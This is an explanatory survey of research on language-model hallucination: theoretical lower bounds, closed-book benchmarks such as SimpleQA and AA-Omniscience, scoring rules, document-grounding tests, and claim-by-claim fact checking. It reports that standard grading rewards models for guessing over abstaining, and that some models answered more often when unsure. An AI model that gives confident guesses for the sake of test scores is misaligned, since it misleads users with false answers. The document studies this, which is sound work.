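Here N is the number of training examples, sr (the singleton rate) is the number of questions that occur exactly once with an answer, divided by N, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model (one that has only been pretrained) should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

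That wording is imprecise, because the formula divides the number of facts that appear once (singletons) by the number of mentions, not by the number of distinct facts. Suppose the data covers 100 prices, of which 20 appear once and 80 appear ten times each. The singleton rate is then 20 out of 820 mentions, or 2.4%, not 20%. The error rate also gives more weight to questions that come up more often. The theorem predicts errors on facts that are missing from the data, not on the singletons, which a model may memorise. The singleton rate only indicates how common the missing facts are.

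The bound is also informative only when the sample is large. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong answers per question and perfect calibration, it is about 18% for 100 million examples and under 8% for one million. Below roughly 330,000 examples it is negative and gives no information. The whole web may well contain more than 330,000 statements of birthdays, but it may not contain that many statements about vaccine prices.

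These assumptions cannot yield a much higher lower bound, because there is a matching upper bound. An algorithm is calibrated and errs at barely more than the singleton rate if it memorises every answer it has seen, guesses evenly among the candidates otherwise, and abstains as often as the training text does.

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version of the singleton argument, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their example of an arbitrary fact is that somebody ate a tuna sandwich at a certain place last Tuesday, as reported in a post. If half of such posts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should hallucinate in about half of the similar posts it generates. The bound assumes that false statements far outnumber true ones and that unseen statements are, on average, as likely as one another to be true.

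Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or in the titles of published papers, which many pages repeat. Yet chatbots are notorious for inventing references. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues reply that these errors do not contradict a lower bound, which sets only a minimum error rate, and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

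Kalai and colleagues call this second source of error a "poor model", and the misclassification theorem covers it too. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same sentence with "He". It must choose between "her mind" and "his mind" without using the pronoun, so it errs at least half the time however much data it has. Letter counting is a more recent example. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, correctly answered "1".

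### Tests and extensions of the singleton bound

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in models small enough to control fully. They took records from the film database IMDb, each with an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and repeated some far more often than others to vary the singleton rate. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 records at a time. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

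When the singleton rate was 100%, the hallucination rate was only 50%. The bound can still hold there, but only if miscalibration accounts for most of the gap, and miscalibration did rise with the singleton rate. The exact coefficients varied so much with model type and size that Miao and Kearns tested only the direction of the relationship. The paper lists Kalai and Vempala as its reviewers, so the check on the theory was not fully independent of the people who proposed it.

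Miao and Kearns also deliberately made models less well calibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which shifts probability towards facts the model has already seen. In language models fine-tuned on short biographies, this cut hallucinations by up to 40% without loss of accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations. This supports the predicted trade-off between calibration and hallucination, although fine-tuning on artificial biographies is very different from pretraining on the web.

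Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that within Kalai and Vempala's framework a model cannot escape hallucination by giving up calibration unless it also stops saying anything new. They define innovation as the probability that a model produces statements outside its training data. A model that hallucinates must innovate, since all the training data in the framework is true, and they prove that a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate. More training data does not remove the problem as long as the model continues to innovate.

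The argument depends heavily on its assumptions. It defines a "fact" as any statement that the source of the training text could produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that Wikipedia does not contain. It also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which suits birthdays but not conclusions reached by reasoning. A model that has learned Shingrix's price of $242.67 per dose can work out that two doses cost about $485, and that new statement is far more likely to be true than one giving a random total.

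### Rare prices and changed prices

The singleton argument fits a price that few pages mention, such as the $237 that one Idaho health district charges for Shingrix. Nothing else in the training data determines that figure, and there are hundreds of plausible alternatives. If the data lacks the price, a calibrated base model that gives a figure will usually give a wrong one. The argument fits imperfectly because prices are not random draws. A model that has seen other clinics' fees can narrow the range, which improves its chances of being right and brings its wrong answers closer to the truth, although the theorem counts a $2 error the same as a $200 error.

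If many pages repeat CDC's private-sector prices, the singleton rate for those prices may be close to zero, and the bound then gives no reason to expect errors. The theory also largely doesn't cover mix-ups between private-sector and contract prices. The arbitrary-facts model allows one correct answer per question, whereas the answer to "What does Shingrix cost?" depends on who is buying. Kalai and colleagues list such hidden context among the limits of their framework, because they judge an error from the question and the response alone.

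The singleton argument applies even less to a price that changed after training. Kalai and Vempala assume "an ideal, unchanging world" and treat outdated training data as a separate cause of hallucination. A model that still gives Shingrix's price from before the 2026 rise has reproduced its training text correctly, so its answer is valid under the theorem, however often the price appeared in the data. The closest cause of error that Kalai and colleagues discuss in the 2025 paper is "distribution shift", a difference between the training data and the questions users later ask, but they prove no bound for it. Their argument about grading does apply to changed prices, because on most tests a model scores better by stating a figure that may be out of date than by abstaining.

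### Why grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors that remain after further training to how models' answers are graded. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best answer has a 40% chance of being right, giving it earns 0.4 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Even an answer with a 1% chance of being right earns more on average than abstaining, so abstaining is never the best choice under this grading.

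The remedy they propose is an old one from school examinations, a penalty for wrong answers. Choose a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2), so the 40% guess scores 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 on average.

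| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Average score of a guess with a 40% chance | Average score of a guess with an 80% chance | Score for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

Other researchers had used such penalties, but Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself and adding it to the widely used tests, since developers can ignore a separate hallucination test. Of ten popular tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, scores chat responses from 1 to 10, and under its instructions an "I don't know" could score lower than a fair response that contains hallucinations.

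In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested how the scoring rule affects whether a fix looks worthwhile. They put 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. As a safeguard, they then had each model answer twice, compare its two answers, and abstain if they disagreed. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, for Gemini from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But when each error lost one point, the safeguard raised Gemini's average score from 0.43 to 0.52.

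When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is weaker evidence for the safeguard, because there the researchers replaced it with a procedure that picks the better of two answers. Stating the penalty alone did not make the models cautious enough. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the safeguard all four averaged below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

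The experiment shows that accuracy scores can make a useful safeguard look bad, but not that they caused the hallucinations in today's chatbots. Showing that would require training similar models under different scoring rules and comparing them. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge a practical weakness in the proposal. People seldom state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a model that abstains well when told the penalty may not do so in ordinary use.

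### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes a stronger claim, that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. The paper defines a formal world in which a function f gives the single correct output for every input. In this world, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from that of f on at least one input.

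The proof uses diagonalisation, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. It lists all the models in some computable collection, at every stage of training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It then defines f so that its value on s₀ differs from h₀'s output, its value on s₁ differs from h₁'s, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong on at least one input. A second construction makes f differ on each input from all the models listed up to that point, so every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. The collection can consist of a single model, so for any computable model there is some f that it gets wrong.

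The construction takes each answer a model gives and defines a different one as correct. This proves that every model fails on some computable truth, but not that this truth resembles anything people ask about. A model can also make infinitely many errors and still have a low error rate, since the errors may be a tiny share of the questions that come up. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem but deny that it explains the problems of real models. The theorem does not prevent a model from getting a finite price list right, because a program can store every entry.

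Xu and colleagues also identify specific tasks that existing models must fail, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. The list has 2ⁿ entries, so for large n no model with a realistic time limit can finish it, though it could still reply that the task is too long.

Kalai and colleagues give the same answer to the general claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator can give the chemical symbol for gold, add 3 and 8, and respond "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, though it is of limited use. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a misconception, because models can abstain.

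The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Xu and colleagues formally define a hallucination as any output that differs from the correct one, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination. But in their discussion they accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also concede that their theorem for all computable models does not apply to a system that draws on outside knowledge from a source such as a search engine or database. No model can answer every computable question correctly, but a system can fall short of that without making false statements.

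Letting a model look things up does not guarantee a true answer either. Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must make errors about a document it has been given, since a system could check each answer against the text and discard those that fail.

### From a base model to a deployed chatbot

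The lower bounds for pretraining apply to base models, but people mostly use models that have been trained further, and that training can change δ. OpenAI's published calibration curves for GPT-4 show that its confidence matched its correctness well on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, and less well afterwards. If δ reaches 0.2, a singleton rate of 20% no longer implies any errors. The model may still make many, because a badly calibrated model can also state falsehoods too often.

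The other inputs are hard to obtain for a commercial chatbot. Calculating the singleton rate requires the full training data. The theorem also weights questions by how often they occur in that data, but users of a price chatbot may ask mostly about a few common vaccines or mostly about obscure ones. A bound on the frequency of errors also does not show whether a typical wrong price is $5 or $100 off, or whether the chatbot warned the reader to check it. Estimating those things requires asking the chatbot questions and comparing its answers with a dated reference.

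## Tests of short factual questions answered from memory

A closed-book test is the most direct way to compare a model's answers with a reference. The tester asks the model short factual questions without giving it documents or a search tool, so it must answer from memory. Each question has one reference answer. A model grader, which is a second language model with written marking instructions, compares each reply with the reference and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Not attempted" covers abstentions such as "I don't know".

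### SimpleQA and its faults

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions from OpenAI, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Human annotators wrote the questions. Each needed a single answer that would not change over time and that a web page supported. To allow only one answer, annotators asked "which city" or "what year" instead of "where" or "when". To make sure the questions were hard, they kept a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong.

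The question "What does Shingrix cost?" breaks these rules, but one about its private-sector price in April 2018 might have passed. The set therefore tests few facts that go out of date, although outdated answers are among the most likely errors about prices.

A second annotator answered each question without seeing the first answer, and Wei and colleagues kept only the questions on which the two agreed. To estimate how many faults remained, they had a third annotator answer 1,000 of these questions. The grader marked 56 of the answers as wrong. The researchers checked these and found that 15 were correct and 13 were the annotator's own mistakes. The other 28 were due to faulty questions, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying by road or by air. Wei and colleagues estimated the set's error rate at about 3%, so even a model with perfect knowledge might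 score only about 97%.

In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google reported more faults. Many questions were near-copies, including 119 that asked for the founding date of a municipality in Colombia. The researchers allowed only one question per source page, removed near-duplicates, and dropped questions whose source websites restrict use by AI developers. They then balanced the topics and types of answer, which left 1,218 questions. Further cuts reduced the set to 1,000.

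When they compared the sources for those 1,218 questions, they removed another 145 (about 12%) as ambiguous or contradictory. That is four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues had estimated, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The earlier steps had favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong, and a question with a faulty reference answer is more likely to be in that group.

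### How the grader treats numbers and hedges

Haas and colleagues also rewrote the marking instructions, which had required a number to match the reference to its last significant figure. The new reference answers give an acceptable range, usually about 1% either way for medium-sized numbers and 5% for very large ones, while small counts must match exactly. This change alone raised the headline score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions. A tolerance can also give credit for a mix-up, such as when a model is asked for the price of Shingrix and gives the price of another vaccine that is within 1% of it.

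Hedged answers are harder to mark. Under the SimpleQA Verified instructions, graders mark a wrong name as incorrect even if it follows "it may be the case that", because the reply commits to an answer. But they mark "around 100k" as not attempted when the correct figure is 120k. A grader could therefore mark "around $185" for Shingrix as not attempted, although it would mislead a buyer almost as much as a plain "$185". Kim and colleagues' stricter definition of hallucination excludes both kinds of hedge, so some answers marked "incorrect" are not hallucinations under it.

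### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test built with less human labour. The researchers work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. A program based on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then filtered and revised them. For example, it turned a vague question about a contract-law case into one that named the court and the year. The researchers also ran the questions on models from several developers to make sure they were difficult. They acknowledge that the wording may suit models from the GPT-5 family better than others.

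Before each question, the researchers tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Their grader has a fourth mark, "partially correct", for replies that are accurate but not at the right level of detail, such as 25 when the reference answer is 24.8. The marking instructions in the 2025 paper are not fully consistent. One rule accepts "100.2 million" as correct for 100 million, but a worked example marks "28.1 million" as only partially correct for 28 million. Another example accepts a height of 1.75 metres when the reference answer is 1.73. Such cases probably have little effect on a total across 6,000 questions, but they would matter in a test of prices to the cent.

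In October 2026 the company replaced the set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it removed "saturated" questions, which no longer distinguish between models, and the 600 it had published. It also added new questions and fixed ambiguous or faulty ones. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions are harder, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

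### Two models on 100 questions

Suppose two models are asked the same 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 40. In the formulas below, n is the number of questions, c the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c ÷ n | 60% | 50% |
| Correct given attempted | c ÷ (c + i) | 60% | 83.3% |
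| F-score | 2c ÷ (n + c + i) | 60% | 62.5% |
| Right minus wrong | 100 × (c − i) ÷ n | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong answers among all questions | i ÷ n | 40% | 10% |
| Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | i ÷ (n − c) | 100% | 20% |

Model A leads only on accuracy. The main measure for both SimpleQA sets is the F-score, which is the harmonic mean of the first two rows. Jackson and colleagues use right minus wrong as their main measure and call it the Omniscience Index. Partially correct answers and abstentions add nothing to this index. Jackson and colleagues call the last row the "hallucination rate", and its denominator includes errors, partial answers and abstentions.

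A headline could call either of the last two rows an "error rate" or a "hallucination rate", so readers need to know the denominator to interpret the figure. The last row is especially easy to misread. A model that never abstains has a rate of 100% even if it gets 99 questions right and one wrong, while a model that answers almost nothing can have a low rate. In September 2026 the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably knows few of the answers. It must have abstained on nearly all the questions it could not answer.

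The other measures have weaknesses too. Wei and colleagues point out that the F-score can reward guessing. Its formula implies that another guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model with an F-score of 40% gains from any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right. Right minus wrong rewards a guess only if that chance is above 50%, but a model that abstains on everything scores 0. When Jackson and colleagues published their first results, a score of 0 would have placed it fourth out of 36 models.

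Which model is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. If each error loses one third of a point, A and B tie at 46.7. A scores higher with a smaller penalty, and B with a larger one. Someone budgeting for a vaccine can follow up an "I don't know" with a phone call, but a wrong price may cost them $100 or more, so B seems the safer choice. B's accuracy may also understate its knowledge, since it might have got some of the 40 skipped questions right.

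### How precise the scores are

A test contains only a sample of the questions that someone could ask. For a share p measured on n questions, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Model A's accuracy of 60% on 100 questions has a margin of error of 9.6 points either way, and model B's 50% has a margin of 9.8, so their 10-point difference could be due to chance. So could their 20-point difference in right minus wrong, where the margin is about 19 points for A and 13 for B. Comparing the models question by question usually gives a narrower margin, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. Even so, 100 questions are too few to rank two models unless the gap is large.

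With 1,000 questions, the margin of error for a share near 50% is about 3 points, and with 3,000 it is just under 2. Jackson and colleagues' hallucination rate has a wider margin than accuracy on a test of the same size, because it uses only the questions a model did not answer correctly. Model B has 50 such questions, so its rate of 20% has a margin of 11 points.

The formula fails when a test finds no errors, because the interval then has no width. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent questions is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A perfect result on 100 questions is therefore still consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%, and it takes about 300 questions without an error to lower that limit to 1%. Laily and colleagues found no fabricated information in eight chatbot conversations, but eight is too few to rule out a high rate.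 The 3/n approximation gives an upper limit of 37.5% of conversations, and the exact calculation, which is better for such a small sample, gives 31%.

These calculations assume that the questions are independent and drawn at random from the population of interest. The 119 questions about Colombian municipalities are not independent, so SimpleQA's effective sample size is somewhat smaller than 4,326. Replies also vary from run to run. Jackson and colleagues ran the same questions ten times with a few models and found that the total score varied very little, but a different set of questions might give a different score.

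### Scores in 2026

At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (right answers minus wrong ones) on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 54. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. The leaders did not include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic introduced later that month. No open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) was in the top three for net score or accuracy.

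Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Since its net score was 46, it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% and its net score imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. As with A and B in the example above, the more accurate model had the lower net score. With 3,000 questions, the 8-point gap between their net scores is too large to be chance, but the 2-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 could be chance.

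Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. It rarely gave a wrong answer, but its net score was outside the top three, so it probably answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

The best scores have risen quickly since the test began. The first three rows below are comparable because they use the original questions, while the last row uses the harder version.

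| Date | Highest net score | Highest accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) | 39% (Grok 4 and GPT-5) | Jackson and colleagues |
| Spring 2026 | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 57% (GPT-5.5) | Artificial Analysis |
| September 2026 | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) | Artificial Analysis |
| November 2026, version 1.1 | 54 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 68% (Claude Fable 5.1) | Artificial Analysis |

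Accuracy and abstention have not always improved together. GPT-6 Astra improved on abstention without losing accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured its hallucination rate at 51%, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Several Claude models got worse at abstaining. Claude Opus 5's net score was 7 points higher than Opus 4.8's, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when unsure.

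Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the original questions correctly, against 65.4% for Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%, and the two changes cancelled out in the net score. Anthropic found the same pattern in its own closed-book tests, where Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

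A model can have a higher hallucination rate than another and still give fewer wrong answers. In the first results, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly. The spring figures for GPT-5.5 imply a higher hallucination rate, about 86%, but wrong answers to only about 37% of all questions. GPT-5.5 guessed slightly more often when it did not know the answer, but it knew more of the answers, so there were fewer questions left to guess on.

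Jackson and colleagues found that larger open-weight models were more accurate but did not reliably have lower hallucination rates. Knowing facts and recognising what one doesn't know therefore seem to be partly separate abilities, and training can improve one without the other.

Some of these scores reflect more than one model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic's safety system passed some flagged questions to the older Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8% of tasks across all of Artificial Analysis's tests, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. The November scores for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 also come from versions with this kind of fallback.

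### What search access changes

All these scores are for models without search. When Haas and colleagues allowed tools, models scored almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, where the best accuracy from memory was 55.3%. A chatbot that searches the web may therefore make far fewer errors on such questions than it would from memory.

The near-perfect result is partly due to how the researchers chose the questions. Every reference answer came from web pages, and they removed questions on which sources disagreed. When a model can search the web, the test mainly measures whether it can find a page and copy the answer. Prices are harder to look up because a search may return several genuine prices for the same vaccine.

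Closed-book knowledge still matters for a model that can search. As Jackson and colleagues argue, a model has to interpret terms and abbreviations correctly to search well, and it may skip the search if it wrongly treats its answer from memory as reliable.

### What the tests leave out

Closed-book scores do not measure how often users encounter errors, because the test makers chose questions that models get wrong. GPT-4o answered 60.8% of SimpleQA incorrectly, but the set includes only questions that at least one of four replies from OpenAI models had already answered incorrectly. Claude models also scored low, so the questions were not hard only for OpenAI's models.

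How often users meet errors depends heavily on how many of their questions are hard. Suppose a chatbot gets 40% of hard questions wrong and 1% of easy ones. Users will meet an error in about 3% of answers if 5% of their questions are hard, and in about 20% if half are, even though the chatbot's score on a closed-book test is the same in both cases.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) comes closer to ordinary use. Its closed-book part starts from questions that reflect the interests of many users and have answers in Wikipedia. But it includes only those that were hard for models, so its error rates are also higher than users would experience.

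Contamination can make scores too high. If a question and its answer are on the public web, a developer may include them in training data, deliberately or not, which can raise a model's score without making it more accurate on other questions about the subject. SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified are both public. Jackson and colleagues published only 10% of their original questions to limit this risk. When Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1, the mean difference between 86 models' scores on its public and private questions was 0.2 points. The new public set was too recent for this comparison to reveal much about contamination, but it provides a baseline. If models later do much better on the public questions, contamination will be a likely reason.

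A model's accuracy in one-line answers may not predict its accuracy in longer ones, a question Wei and colleagues left open. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) describes a way to examine this by asking a model five short questions one at a time, then combining them in a single longer request, and checking whether the model gives the same facts both times. A chatbot could give the right price for one dose of Shingrix when asked only for that, yet get it wrong in a page of advice about shingles vaccination.

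## Checking answers against documents and claim by claim

Most chatbot answers contain several sentences and can mix true statements with false ones, so a single grade for the whole answer doesn't show which parts are wrong. Researchers grade such answers in two main ways. They can give the model a document, tell it to use nothing else, and compare its output with that document, which tests faithfulness. Or they can let the model answer freely, split the answer into claims, and look for evidence on each one, which mostly tests factuality.

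### Deciding whether a sentence follows from a text

Graders for document-based tests build on a standard task called natural language inference. The grader receives a premise (the source text) and a hypothesis (a sentence from the answer), and classifies whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. A premise entails a hypothesis if anyone who accepts the premise must also accept the hypothesis. Cherif explains that the grader's probability of entailment serves as a measure of how well the source supports the sentence.

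Suppose the source is one sentence: "In August 2026 the private-sector price of Shingrix was $242.667 per dose."

| Sentence in the answer | Relation to the source |
|---|---|
| The private-sector price was about $243 per dose in August 2026 | Entailed, if the grader allows rounding |
| The private-sector price was $185 per dose in August 2026 | Contradicted |
| The private-sector price rose during 2026 | Neither, because the source gives only one price |
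| Shingrix costs $243 | Unclear, because the buyer, unit and date are missing |

The third sentence is true, but it counts as an error in a test that forbids outside knowledge. Two careful graders could disagree about the fourth.

Some testers train a model for this one task, while others give a general-purpose language model written grading instructions. Cherif notes that a general-purpose grader can catch subtler problems, but it costs more and can hallucinate too.

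### Vectara's summarisation leaderboard

The best-known document test comes from Vectara, a company that sells tools for building chatbots that answer from supplied documents. Each model summarises the same articles. Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, then gives every summary a score between 0 and 1, and any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of the summaries a model produced that count as hallucinations, so a summary with one invented figure counts the same as a summary with five.

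The prompt instructs the model to use only the passage, infer nothing, and keep the summary within 20% of the original length. It also includes a fixed sentence for declining when the text is unreadable or insufficient.

In late 2025 Vectara replaced its dataset because the leading models all had similar scores near the top. The new set has 7,731 articles, up from 1,000. They are as long as 32,000 tokens and cover subjects such as law, medicine and finance. About half contain complex material, such as an electronics manual's explanation of which pins control how a device starts up. Most models hallucinated more on the new set, and rates were higher for complex articles and generally for longer ones.

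Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at launch, 3.3%. The much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Developers have since replaced these models. A possible explanation for the higher rates is that models trained to reason add their own conclusions, which the prompt forbids. Some of these additions might be correct, but we can't tell how many from the rates alone.

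Sampling error is small on a test this large, about 0.4 percentage points either way for a rate of 3.3%. Refusals could matter more, since they are left out of the denominator. A model that summarises 95% of the articles and hallucinates in 3.3% of those summaries would have a rate of 8.1% on the full set if it had also hallucinated on every article it declined. Vectara publishes an answer rate for this reason, and its launch charts left out models that answered less than 95% of the time.

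Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the detector. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a paper about Vectara's own work, acknowledges limitations in current detection methods and introduces a replacement grader, FaithJudge. FaithJudge is a language model that receives human-labelled examples of hallucinations before it grades a new answer.

Vectara also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells access to HHEM and to a tool that corrects hallucinations, and its announcement of the new dataset ends by recommending both. The dataset's articles are private, which keeps them out of training data but prevents outsiders from checking the verdicts.

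### Google DeepMind's FACTS tests

The Decoder's *Google Deepmind launches new AI fact-checking benchmark with Gemini in the lead* describes the first version of Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding test. Models summarised documents of up to 32,000 tokens, rephrased them and answered questions about them. People wrote and checked the tasks, and avoided any that needed creativity, expert knowledge or mathematics. Several grader models marked each answer, and the final score was the average of their marks. Averaging reduces the effect of one grader's errors, but not of errors that all the graders share.

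In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) combined an updated version with three other tests, which cover answers from memory, answers found by searching, and questions about images. According to InfoQ (2026), the four tests have 3,513 examples in total, split into public and private sets. Kaggle, a data-science platform that Google owns, keeps the private sets and runs the models on them.

Gemini 3 Pro came first at launch. *The FACTS Leaderboard* gives it 69.0% (±2.1 points) on grounding and an average of 68.8% across all four tests. About 31% of its answers therefore failed the grounding test, while Vectara's detector rejected 13.6% of its summaries. The two tests use different documents, tasks and graders, so these figures don't contradict each other. But a model evidently doesn't have a single error rate for working from documents, though a reader who saw only one of these figures could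 easily think it did.

### Medical questions written from textbooks

Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026) used medically trained graders in *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks*. An open model, LLaMA-70B-Instruct, wrote a question and its answer from each of a set of passages in public-domain textbooks. The graders saw each question and answer beside the source passage, rated the pair's relevance to general practice from 1 to 5, and could flag a factual error or another problem.

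Of 5,543 answers, 1,090 (19.7%, 95% interval 18.6 to 20.7) counted as hallucinations. Yet 98.8% of the responses received the highest rating for "plausibility", and Colelough and colleagues conclude that the answers almost always seem plausible to a non-expert.

The plausibility figure only weakly supports that conclusion, because it is the share of pairs with the top relevance rating. A question about a common drug is highly relevant to general practice even if the answer gives an absurd dose. The errors may well have looked convincing, but the annotators did not rate that.

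The 19.7% also includes irrelevant answers and failures to follow instructions, because the study's definition of hallucination covers more than invented facts. Annotators raised 1,102 flags of both kinds, only 12 more than the number of hallucinations, so nearly every flagged pair seems to have counted as a hallucination. There were 43 flags per 100 list questions and 32 per 100 multiple-choice questions, but only 10 to 13 per 100 in the other formats. A list can fail because it leaves something out, and a test with fewer list questions would probably have produced a lower rate.

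Agreement between annotators is also hard to judge from the headline figure alone. Two people checked about 45% of the pairs, and their judgements of whether a pair was valid had a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.92 but an average Fleiss' kappa of only 0.23. They may have agreed mostly on the sound answers and less on the faulty ones.

In a second experiment, clinicians ranked answers from eight models. Colelough and colleagues report that the hallucination rate fell from 27.1% for a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to 9.3% for one with 70 billion. The six models they name all have at least ten billion parameters, so it is unclear where the 27.1% figure comes from. Models that hallucinated less tended to get higher usefulness ratings, but with only eight models this could be chance (correlation −0.71, p = 0.058).

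### Splitting a long answer into claims

A document test requires someone to supply the document. For an answer written from memory or after a web search, the grader has to find the evidence. The usual method goes back to FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. They asked models for biographies, split the texts into short "atomic" facts, and checked each one against Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts it supports. ChatGPT scored 58% at the time.

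In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, extended the method beyond biographies. Their question set, LongFact, covers 38 topics, and their grader, SAFE, uses Google Search instead of a fixed encyclopedia. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) says that most later work still uses SAFE.

1. *Split the answer.* A language model breaks each sentence into single claims. "GSK makes Shingrix, which adults take in two doses" becomes one claim about the maker and one about the doses.
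2. *Make each claim self-contained.* "It costs $185" becomes "Shingrix costs $185 per dose", because a search for "it costs $185" would be useless.
3. *Search.* The model writes a query, receives short extracts from Google's results, and uses them to write the next query. It does this five times per claim.
4. *Judge.* The model reasons about whether the search results support the claim.
5. *Score.* The program counts the supported and unsupported claims.

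The second step can introduce errors. Suppose an answer correctly says that the list price for private buyers was $215.51 in March 2026. If the rewritten claim drops "in March 2026", a grader that finds the August list will mark it false.

For the last step, a simple share of correct claims favours short, cautious answers. A model could write one safe sentence and score 100%. Jerry Wei and colleagues therefore combined precision, the share of claims that are supported, with a form of recall that rewards a model for saying enough. With S supported claims, N unsupported ones and a target of K supported claims,

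precision = S ÷ (S + N)

recall = the smaller of S ÷ K and 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

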